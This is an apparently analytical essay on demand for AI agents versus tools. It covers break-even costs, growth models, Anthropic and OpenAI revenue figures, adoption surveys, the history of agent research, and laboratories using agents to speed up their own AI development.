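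Suppose a customer service enquiry costs $5 when a member of staff with a tool deals with it and 50 cents when an agent does. Nobody reviews the agent's conversations, because reading them would take almost as long as having them. If the agent passes every enquiry it can't handle to a person, each failure costs the company the usual $5 plus the agent's 50 cents, and the agent breaks even at a success rate of 10%. If it gives wrong answers instead, and each costs another $20 in refunds or lost business, it has to succeed 82% of the time to break even. An agent that passes on the enquiries it can't handle may therefore be worth more to the company than one that solves more enquiries but gives wrong answers to the rest.

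Tools also do well in customer service. One of the studies that Lijo collected found that an AI assistant helped less-skilled support staff resolve 30% more problems an hour, while the most skilled gained little. This lowers the cost of human support and makes an agent harder to justify. Customer service made up only a few percent of the agent actions that Anthropic counted, but its share of the jobs was probably larger, because a conversation with a customer needs far fewer actions than a software repair.

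In medicine the size of L depends on the task. A wrong prescription can kill someone, so an agent that prescribes has to be about as reliable as a doctor, and somebody has to establish that it is. By the rule that Lijo used, showing that an agent fails less than once in a thousand cases takes about 3,000 checked cases without an error. Doctors may also want something other than speed from AI. In another study in Lijo's collection, physicians who used it took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning. They got that benefit from a tool, with no autonomy at all. Sending appointment reminders, on the other hand, is low-risk work, and an agent could take it over in the same hospital. (The law also affects the choice, because it decides which party pays when something goes wrong.)

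These examples suggest that buyers will want autonomy first in jobs where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, and those are often not the highest-paid jobs.

### Adding up the whole economy

A company that buys only tools can't use more of them than its staff have time to operate. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) applies the same limit to a whole economy in a theoretical model. In the model, total output is always higher with autonomous AI than with AI that can only assist people, because assistive AI leaves some computing power idle when there aren't enough people to assist. But the least knowledgeable workers always gain from assistive AI, compared with having no AI.

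Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, tried to put numbers on the difference. Sytsma compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, it can also replace them. The model gives each economy a production function, an equation for how much it makes from what it has:

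Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of agents. Sytsma set α, which measures the importance of capital, at 0.35. The number of workers that one agent equals, ω, ranges from 1 to 10.

The second equation adds agents to workers, so the two are perfect substitutes. An agent with an ω of 1 can replace any worker, however many agents are already at work. If an economy with 100 workers gains 100 such agents, its labour doubles and its output rises by about 57%, even if it buys no more machines. Tool World has no N, so its labour can grow only if its population does.

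In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, each doing the work of 1 to 20 people. Their number grows with the stock of computing hardware, and starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, it can grow faster than the hardware. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so keeping up the pace of research takes more and more researchers, and only Agent World can supply them quickly.

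Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (economy without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and the median gap was 2.6 points. Its average output in 2045 was 3.55 times Tool World's. Elsewhere in the report, Sytsma describes this ratio as three times and as nearly four.

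Even 3.55 overstates the usual result, because a few runs with explosive growth pull the average up. If both economies grew at their median rates for twenty years, Agent World would be about 1.65 times as large as Tool World. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by a small margin, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power. The equations for Agent World also leave out the help that human researchers get from tools, so Agent World can do slightly worse when it has very few agents.

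The large gap mostly follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. The number of people limits growth only in Tool World, which is why Sytsma calls the result unsurprising. The model also assumes that developers have solved safety and control, that workers who lose their jobs to agents move smoothly into other work, and that every agent is at least as productive as the average worker. In the buyer's formula, p is 100%, and L and the cost of review are both zero. The model therefore leaves out the hardest part of the buyer's decision, and Sytsma presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits.

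The gap also depends heavily on agents being perfect substitutes for human workers. If agents work best alongside people, as studies of current AI often find, the size of the human workforce would limit growth in both worlds, and the gap would be much smaller. Sytsma also describes Tool World as having narrow, specialised systems and Agent World as possibly having artificial general intelligence. The model therefore changes both the range of tasks AI can do and its autonomy, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from letting AI act on its own.

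Sytsma also estimated that, to justify staying in Tool World until 2045, safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's output, depending on how much a society dislikes risk. Sytsma found this surprisingly low, given that the model assumes away nearly every problem with agents. A society that took the risk of a catastrophe seriously could easily value avoiding it at more than that.

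Other economists' forecasts vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, and the modest one adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports forecasts of AI's contribution over the next decade that range from 0.1% to 30% a year. These figures won't be much use to a company choosing between a tool and an agent this year. It would learn more by giving an agent a few hundred of its own tasks, checking every one, and adding up what the failures cost.

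## What are customers paying for now?

By late 2026 thousands of companies had tried agents on their own work, and the financial accounts of the firms that sell agents give some idea of how the trials went. But few of those accounts separate agents from tools such as chatbots, so a rise in AI revenue may reflect demand for agents or only for AI in general.

### Anthropic's accounts

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), because investors can sue a company that misstates its revenue in a prospectus. Anthropic filed this one with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before selling shares to the public.

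*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. About 80% of this was usage-based, meaning customers paid according to how much they used the models, and the rest came from subscriptions. Usage-based revenue shows demand for AI in general, not only for autonomous agents. For example, an insurer that has Claude sort a million letters into categories also pays by usage, although a person or an ordinary program decides what happens to each letter.

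*看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's prospectus, gives the figures closest to the question of autonomy. In the third quarter, users of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, spent less than $75 a month on average if they did not use Claude Code. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about twenty times as much, up to $1,500 a month.

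This comparison overstates how much more customers pay for the agent, because it sets the heaviest users of one product against the average user of the others. The average developer spends $150 to $250 a month on Claude Code, two or three times the $75, according to Anthropic documentation cited in *TokenBudgeting*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026). Even this gap doesn't isolate what customers pay for autonomy, since programmers and office staff do different work, and some of the people without Claude Code may use Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Still, it is among the few figures that compare spending on an agent with spending on anything else, and buyers pay more for the agent.

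Customers also came back. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 organisations each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year before. The company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers, excluding individual subscribers, spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, even counting those who gave up Claude. But this covers only one year, and it includes every use of the models, not just agents.

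Anthropic's customers came close to covering its costs. The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, and 华尔街见闻 reports that its revenue for each dollar spent on computing rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08. In the third quarter it lost $567 million. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, had expected a small loss because of payments to the company's foundation. The widely reported $80.7 billion net loss for the first half came mostly from convertible notes, whose accounting value rose as the company's valuation increased.

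In a later filing, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at about $81 billion as of 31 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that this figure scales up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full year. Third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, multiplied by four, gives $68 billion. The difference probably reflects growth during the autumn, but nobody outside the company has checked the internal data behind the higher figure.

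Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale is evidence of what investors expect customers to buy in future years, not of what customers have already bought.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has not published accounts, so its numbers come from journalists who learned what it told investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up almost 50% from the second, while the adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

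| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the figures come from | Filings | Press reports of an investor call and documents |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Run-rate revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of September) |

The two revenue lines are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Run-rate figures also vary by source. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, but the later reports put it at about $50 billion for that month.

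About half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue came from consumers, and the company had more than 100 million paying users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). If nearly all of those users are consumers, they pay about $17 a month each, probably mostly for a general-purpose chatbot. Business revenue is growing faster. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it doubled in the third quarter, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that businesses now supply most of the revenue. OpenAI is promoting Codex, its coding agent, to attract more of them.

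The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to better models, steep price cuts and more attention to agents. All three happened at once, so the sales growth is weak evidence about demand for autonomy.

### Who pays the full price

Customers might be buying agents only because the sellers charge too little for them. Willison (2026), a programmer, reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that he paid $200 for a month of subscriptions to Claude Code and Codex, and that the same usage would have cost $2,180 at the companies' list prices. List prices are not the companies' costs, but a discount of more than 90% makes it hard to tell how much individual subscribers value the product.

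Large companies get no such discount. According to Willison, Anthropic moved its Enterprise plan to $20 a person per month plus list price for usage, probably in November 2025, and OpenAI followed in April 2026. Both companies released more expensive models that April. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as its predecessor. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 for the same text because it splits text into more tokens. Anthropic's revenue still rose 144% that quarter. Higher prices must account for some of this growth, but customers who wanted agents only at a discount would have cut back.

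By contrast, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but about 50 million consumer subscribers, so fewer than 6% paid for it. Revenue may therefore understate demand for such tools, because a student who gets a good explanation from the free version benefits without buying anything.

Some buyers objected to the cost of agents. Uber spent its annual budget for coding agents in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said that a quarter of the company's code changes came through Claude Code, but he could not connect this to a 25% increase in useful features for customers. Microsoft cancelled some Claude Code licences, partly to save money and partly to move its engineers to its own agent. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's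 story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

Huang and colleagues talked with more than 50 companies and found that most now cap what each employee can spend. The caps ranged from $250 a month to tens of thousands of dollars. Some employees at an aerospace manufacturer with a $250 cap reached it in four days. A travel company changed its default model from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet.

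These companies rationed their agents but mostly kept them. A programmer who moves from Opus to Sonnet still has an agent, just a cheaper one. Macdonald's complaint matters more in the long run, because a company that can't find the benefit will eventually stop paying. SemiAnalysis sells investors revenue forecasts for AI companies, so its confidence that spending will continue is partly a sales pitch.

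### Estimates of the whole market

The broadest estimate of spending comes from *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' yearly report on AI in business. It puts enterprise spending on generative AI at $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Coding was the largest kind of application, at $34 billion, followed by chatbots at $25 billion. Spending on the AI laboratories' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year.

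Menlo has invested in Anthropic and in OpenRouter, which supplies its usage figures. Menlo gains if people believe that the market is large and that Anthropic leads it.

Menlo's $177 billion total looks like an annual rate rather than money companies had already spent. Menlo attributes 69% of it, or about $122 billion, to the leading laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in only about $56 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from consumers as well as businesses. Their latest run rates add up to $131 billion, which is much closer to Menlo's figure.

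Other estimates differ far more than this. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely quoted figures for 2025, which range from Menlo's $37 billion for the United States (since lowered to $33 billion) to a forecast of nearly $1.5 trillion for the world from the research firm Gartner. Because the totals cover different things, they are poor evidence of anything except growth.

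The split by type of application is more useful. Customers who buy a coding product in 2026 are mostly buying an agent, so the $34 billion does show demand for autonomy, while the $25 billion for chatbots mostly shows demand for tools. Huang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis find a larger gap. They estimate that coding accounts for more than 70% of the combined recurring revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, including what coding companies such as Cursor pay for the models behind their products. This is also an estimate, and SemiAnalysis has its own model to sell, but it mentions no stake in OpenRouter.

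### Why tokens are a poor measure of value

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. According to Menlo Ventures, agents now generate 80% of the tokens that pass through it, about seven times as many as people do. This share reflects how much agents read and write, which is only loosely related to how much customers value them.

Part of the reason is mechanical. A language model has no memory between calls, so an agent sends it the record of the whole job at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. In a job of 50 steps, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 50,000 at the last, or 1,275,000 in all. Someone who asks a chatbot one question might use 1,000. By token count, the job is worth 1,275 questions, though the customer may have got one small repair to a program. (The bill rises less steeply, because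 sellers charge much less for text that the model has recently read.)

Prices differ between models too. Menlo found that open-source models handled 19% of usage and received 4% of spending.

People can also waste tokens deliberately. Early in 2026 Meta encouraged its staff to use as much AI as possible, and an employee built a dashboard that ranked the 250 heaviest users. Huang and colleagues report that people set agents to do research for hours just to win titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user alone used about 280 billion. The dashboard came down two days after the press reported it. Companies surveyed for the investment firm ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* called token counts a poor measure of success because they distort what people do. The companies preferred to charge each department for its use and measure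 how quickly it finished its work.

### What happened when a better model arrived

Agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled within a week of Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It passed human traffic in early February, after two more launches, and has since grown 37-fold, while human traffic has grown fivefold.

A better model made it worth handing over tedious work that companies already had; the amount of that work did not triple in a week. A survey before November that asked businesses how much they would spend on agents would have missed most of this demand, because it was latent. Willison, who dates the change to the same month, thinks the models had become good enough to rely on. This also answers Mowery and Rosenberg's old complaint about need and demand, since the need stayed the same while the price of meeting it fell.

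The spike could also come from developers trying out a new release. They choose OpenRouter because it lets them switch between models easily, so a week of trials proves little. The growth since February is harder to dismiss, although it overlaps with the months when Meta and others were urging employees to use more tokens.

Revenue shows the same pattern with fewer of these problems. Azhar finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers moving the same work to each new model could produce that share, but it could not explain why Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its revenue a year before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, also links the company's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models were weaker than its rivals'.

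So demand for agents seems to depend mainly on what they can do. That fits the economists' finding that an advance in knowledge often comes first and sales then pay for the improvements. It also counts against the claim that customers have no use for agents, since a better agent would then have changed demand very little.

### How long people let agents work alone

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the best source on how much autonomy users allow agents, which sales do not show. It found that experienced users were more willing than new ones to let Claude Code run without approvals. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's public API, using a tool that lets researchers study conversations without exposing what individuals wrote.

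The researchers measured the length of turns in Claude Code, from a person's instruction until the agent stops. They concentrated on the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. Over three months it rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45, according to Anthropic. The increase was steady across several model releases. If better models were the only cause, it should have jumped at each release, so the researchers concluded that people were also growing more willing to leave the agent alone.

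The figure later fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests this may be partly because people returned from the winter holidays and switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, and the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session.

The study is direct evidence of demand for autonomy, since users chose how long to let the agent run. But 42 minutes was an extreme, and the typical turn was much shorter, so most of the time people were working with something nearer to a tool. Yet in tests by METR, a then-leading model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic's researchers warn that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, since METR's is the time a human would need and theirs is the time the agent ran. They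 still concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

This gap could mean that buyers are cautious or that they do not want more. The trend over those months suggests caution, as does a later study by Anthropic's economists of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, and that the share of projects with signs of a coding agent on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. People would be unlikely to use agents this much if they found them disappointing.

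### Agents for consumers

Consumers got general agents in 2026. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts a person connects to them. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's competing agent, Muse, in its first month and a half.

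So far, these numbers show little more than interest. Setting up an account takes a few minutes, and Meta can offer one to its billions of existing users. A person who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT gets both the chatbot and the agent, so the payment doesn't show which one they wanted. Better evidence would be how many people still let their Muse buy things after six months, or how many cancel if OpenAI takes Dots out of the cheaper plan.

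The same bundling is about to make business figures harder to interpret. Rijo (2026) explains in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot in September, so that a user can ask a question and assign a long task in the same conversation. Cowork had spread faster than Claude Code did at the same point after its launch. After the merger, nobody outside the company will be able to tell how much of a subscription pays for answering questions and how much for carrying out tasks.

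Sellers still limit autonomy where consumers could lose a lot. In November Anthropic opened a personal finance feature to its American subscribers. Claude can read a customer's linked bank accounts but can't move money, according to EconoTimes, so for now the feature is a tool rather than an autonomous agent.

### The companies that have not bought much

Adoption across the whole economy is far less impressive than the revenue. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 16% of American employees said they used AI at work every day, and 53% said they used it at least a few times a year. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August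 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same as the year before.

None of the three surveys separates agents from tools, so their results count against AI in general as much as against autonomy. McKinsey's is the hardest for sellers to explain, because if agents were saving buyers a lot of money, the share of companies noticing savings should have risen in a year when spending multiplied.

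The concentration of spending among a small share of companies explains some of the puzzle. Huang and colleagues cite data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Customers at the 99th percentile spend nearly $90,000 a year on AI per employee, those at the 90th about $7,300, and the median customer $136. A few thousand companies can multiply the revenue of two laboratories without changing how a typical firm answers a survey. Ramp's customers are keener on technology than most, so the median across all companies is probably lower. The benefits may also take time to appear in company accounts, or, as at Uber, companies may be unable to find them. The McKinsey figure does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

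Surveys by companies that sell AI give quite different results from the Census Bureau's. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, more than nine in ten organisations used AI to help with coding, 86% used coding agents for code that went into real products, and more than half used agents for jobs with several steps. The two sets of results cannot both describe ordinary businesses, most of which write no code. Anthropic's survey is informative about companies with software teams, and it suggests that agents have become normal in them.

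### Which work has moved to agents

Software has moved furthest toward autonomous agents by every available measure, and most of the spending that clearly goes to autonomy is on coding. Menlo Ventures attributes this to coding agents having somewhere to act, a routine they can learn, and results that a person or a test can verify. The same conditions lower the cost of failure in the break-even formula. Law is starting to follow. Harvey and Legora, which sell AI to law firms, rebuilt their contract-review products around agents after the models improved.

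Agents for general office work are at an earlier stage. Cowork's quick early adoption suggests that people want them, but the typical Enterprise user without Claude Code still costs an employer less than $75 a month. That pays for a lot of chat but few long tasks.

Finance still mostly uses tools rather than agents. Analysts and data scientists at asset managers and regional banks told SemiAnalysis that their employers let them use little beyond what Microsoft's platform provides. Recruiting has also gained from tools. A recruiter at Amazon who places senior engineers said that AI had halved a process that used to take six to nine months, though it only took notes in interviews and wrote reports. The managers at the aerospace manufacturer would like to keep agents away from some work. They kept the monthly spending cap low partly because they feared that employees with a larger budget would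 automate tasks like writing emails, which they thought people should do.

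## What moves the laboratories, investors and governments that fund agents?

Customers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on coding agents, but researchers were building agents more than ten years before anyone could buy one. If curiosity drives the technology, the clearest evidence should be in who funded that early work and what they expected in return.

### Agents before there were buyers

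Much of the best-known work came from DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 with the aim of "solving intelligence". Its early investors included the venture fund of Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal. In December 2013 DeepMind's researchers described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It beat earlier programs at six of the games and a skilled human at three. Google bought DeepMind a month later for a reported £400 million, before the company had released a product.

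By 2015 DeepMind's method could learn 49 games, but it trained a separate network for each, so each network could play only one game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Google got some practical use from the team, which cut the energy needed to cool its data centres by up to 40%, but this did not come close to covering the team's cost. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion it had lent DeepMind.

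OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders wrote that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and donors pledged $1 billion, though they gave much less. A year later OpenAI released Universe, software that let an agent use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the keyboard and mouse. It came with more than a thousand environments, mostly browser games. An agent had to try actions largely at random until one earned a reward, which is far too slow for a task like booking a flight, and OpenAI soon dropped the project.

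Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the project came too early because its agents lacked the general knowledge that language models later supplied. He also said the team had wanted agents that could do office work. So these researchers had no customer but, like the laser's inventors, had a use in mind.

Agents built on language models came next. In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google published ReAct, a method in which the model writes down its reasoning, chooses an action such as a search, reads the result and repeats the cycle. Most agents still work roughly this way.

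The first agent to reach a wide public was AutoGPT. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, put it online for free in March 2023. It gave GPT-4 a goal and let the model set its own sub-tasks. More than 100,000 people bookmarked it on GitHub within weeks. Users paid OpenAI for every step AutoGPT took, and many found that it went round in circles without finishing anything. By October Richards had raised $12 million from a venture capital firm.

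None of these backers had a customer for an agent when they started. Curiosity, or something close to it, explains Richards's first version and perhaps the donations to OpenAI. Google's motive is less clear. It acquired a rare group of researchers, kept them away from its competitors and could use their methods elsewhere in its business. Hughes made much the same bargain with Maiman.

### When did revenue become the stated reason?

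OpenAI was the first of the new laboratories to change its explanation. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said at an event in May that the company had never made any revenue and had no plans to. He had promised investors, half in jest, that once OpenAI built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. OpenAI later advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". When it began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it described commercial products as a way to fund its mission.

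Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, made the same change in about two years. At its launch it said it would focus mainly on research that might find commercial uses later. By April 2023 it was telling investors, in a pitch document that TechCrunch obtained, that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. That month Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, a few months after the success of ChatGPT had alarmed the company.

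Anthropic's finances also show the change. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's prospectus. Computing cost more than ten times revenue in 2023 and 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May, which it planned to spend on safety research, computing to meet growing demand for Claude, and products.

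Across the industry, laboratories mostly presented sales as a way to pay for research until around 2023. Since then they have usually justified new spending by pointing to customers. The change came a little later for agents. In January 2025 Altman predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and within two months both OpenAI and Anthropic had agents on sale or in public testing.

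The official missions, though, have hardly changed. Google DeepMind still says it is committed to "solving intelligence, to advance science". Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus from two days before its shares began trading, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. Its seven founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so investors would have trouble forcing it to drop a project the founders believed in.

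A mission like this is easy to publish, and it is hard to say how much it affects what a company builds. It could matter a great deal if sales disappointed, though Anthropic has not yet had to choose between cutting its research on general agents and continuing it. A company that wanted only profit would cut that research, while founders who think they are building the most important technology in history might continue for as long as they had money.

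### Research moves to the companies

In 2013 a university group could still have done the Atari work. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) reports that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs in the United States who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. In 2021, American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies around the world spent more than $340 billion.

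According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before, although universities still wrote more of the most-cited papers.

These figures show who has the money to act on curiosity. They don't show motives, since a scientist can be as curious at Google as at Princeton. Yao and Richards could test their ideas cheaply on existing models, but the money to train a new model now comes almost entirely from companies, which mostly want a profit-related reason to spend it.

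### Agents that work for the laboratory

A laboratory can benefit from an agent it never sells, because building AI is mostly work on a computer, which agents can help with. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, wrote the first version of Claude Code for his own use in late 2024, and his colleagues were using it before the company offered it to customers in February 2025.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own software, up from a few percent before Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated getting about four times as much done as they would have without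 AI, which Anthropic thinks is also somewhat too high.

Tests with a fixed goal are better evidence. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to speed up the code. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

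In another experiment, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They proposed and ran their own experiments and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over well to full-sized models.

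Claude is weaker at deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. These results are less impressive than they sound because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was wrong, and another copy of Claude did the judging.

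Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind reported that its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up.

The two companies' figures conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic measures how much of its code AI wrote, but its engineers still direct and review the work. DeepMind counts how often a person had to take part, which is closer to a measure of autonomy. A company could easily have AI write 80% of its code while people take part in 88% of the changes.

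DeepMind's message then changed within weeks. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers a 29 November interview in which DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have used the term more loosely than the October report did, since it covers everything from helping engineers find bugs to replacing them.

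The laboratories now include recursive self-improvement in their business plans. Mowshowitz, in his reading of Anthropic's prospectus, identifies this "closing the loop" as the core of the plan and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

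凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) describes what Anthropic added to its risk warnings in November. Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the threshold for AI-driven progress in its safety policy, and that it had noticed an earlier jump in the speed of its research only afterwards. It also said it did not intend to let Claude design new leading models without effective human oversight. According to the article, a sceptic could read the whole passage as advertising, because a company about to sell shares gains from seeming close to a breakthrough.

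The motive is plausible even without the forecasts. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, about 60% of its revenue. If better agents made that research 10% more productive, they would be worth nearly $1 billion to the company every six months, even if it sold none. This is demand in that the laboratory wants the agents for what they can do. Outside buyers have an indirect role, because Anthropic must eventually recover most of the $9.7 billion from sales of better models or from investors who expect such sales.

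### Is research where the money is?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the laboratories overrate research as a use for AI. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, sets out their case. American output per hour grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Research and development accounted for around 0.4 percentage points of that, or about a fifth. Half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

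American firms spend about $5 trillion a year on buildings and equipment and about $1 trillion on research. The country spends about twenty times as much on all labour as on researchers' labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that anyone who can automate work should start with ordinary jobs, where most of the wages are. Firms also have less reason to automate researchers because others copy their results, leaving them with only part of the benefit of their own research.

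They apply the same caution to AI research itself. If software could improve software without any other input, progress might feed on itself, but researchers also need computing to run experiments. How far progress can go then depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weight on both inputs (an assumption for illustration), the standard equation is:

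output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

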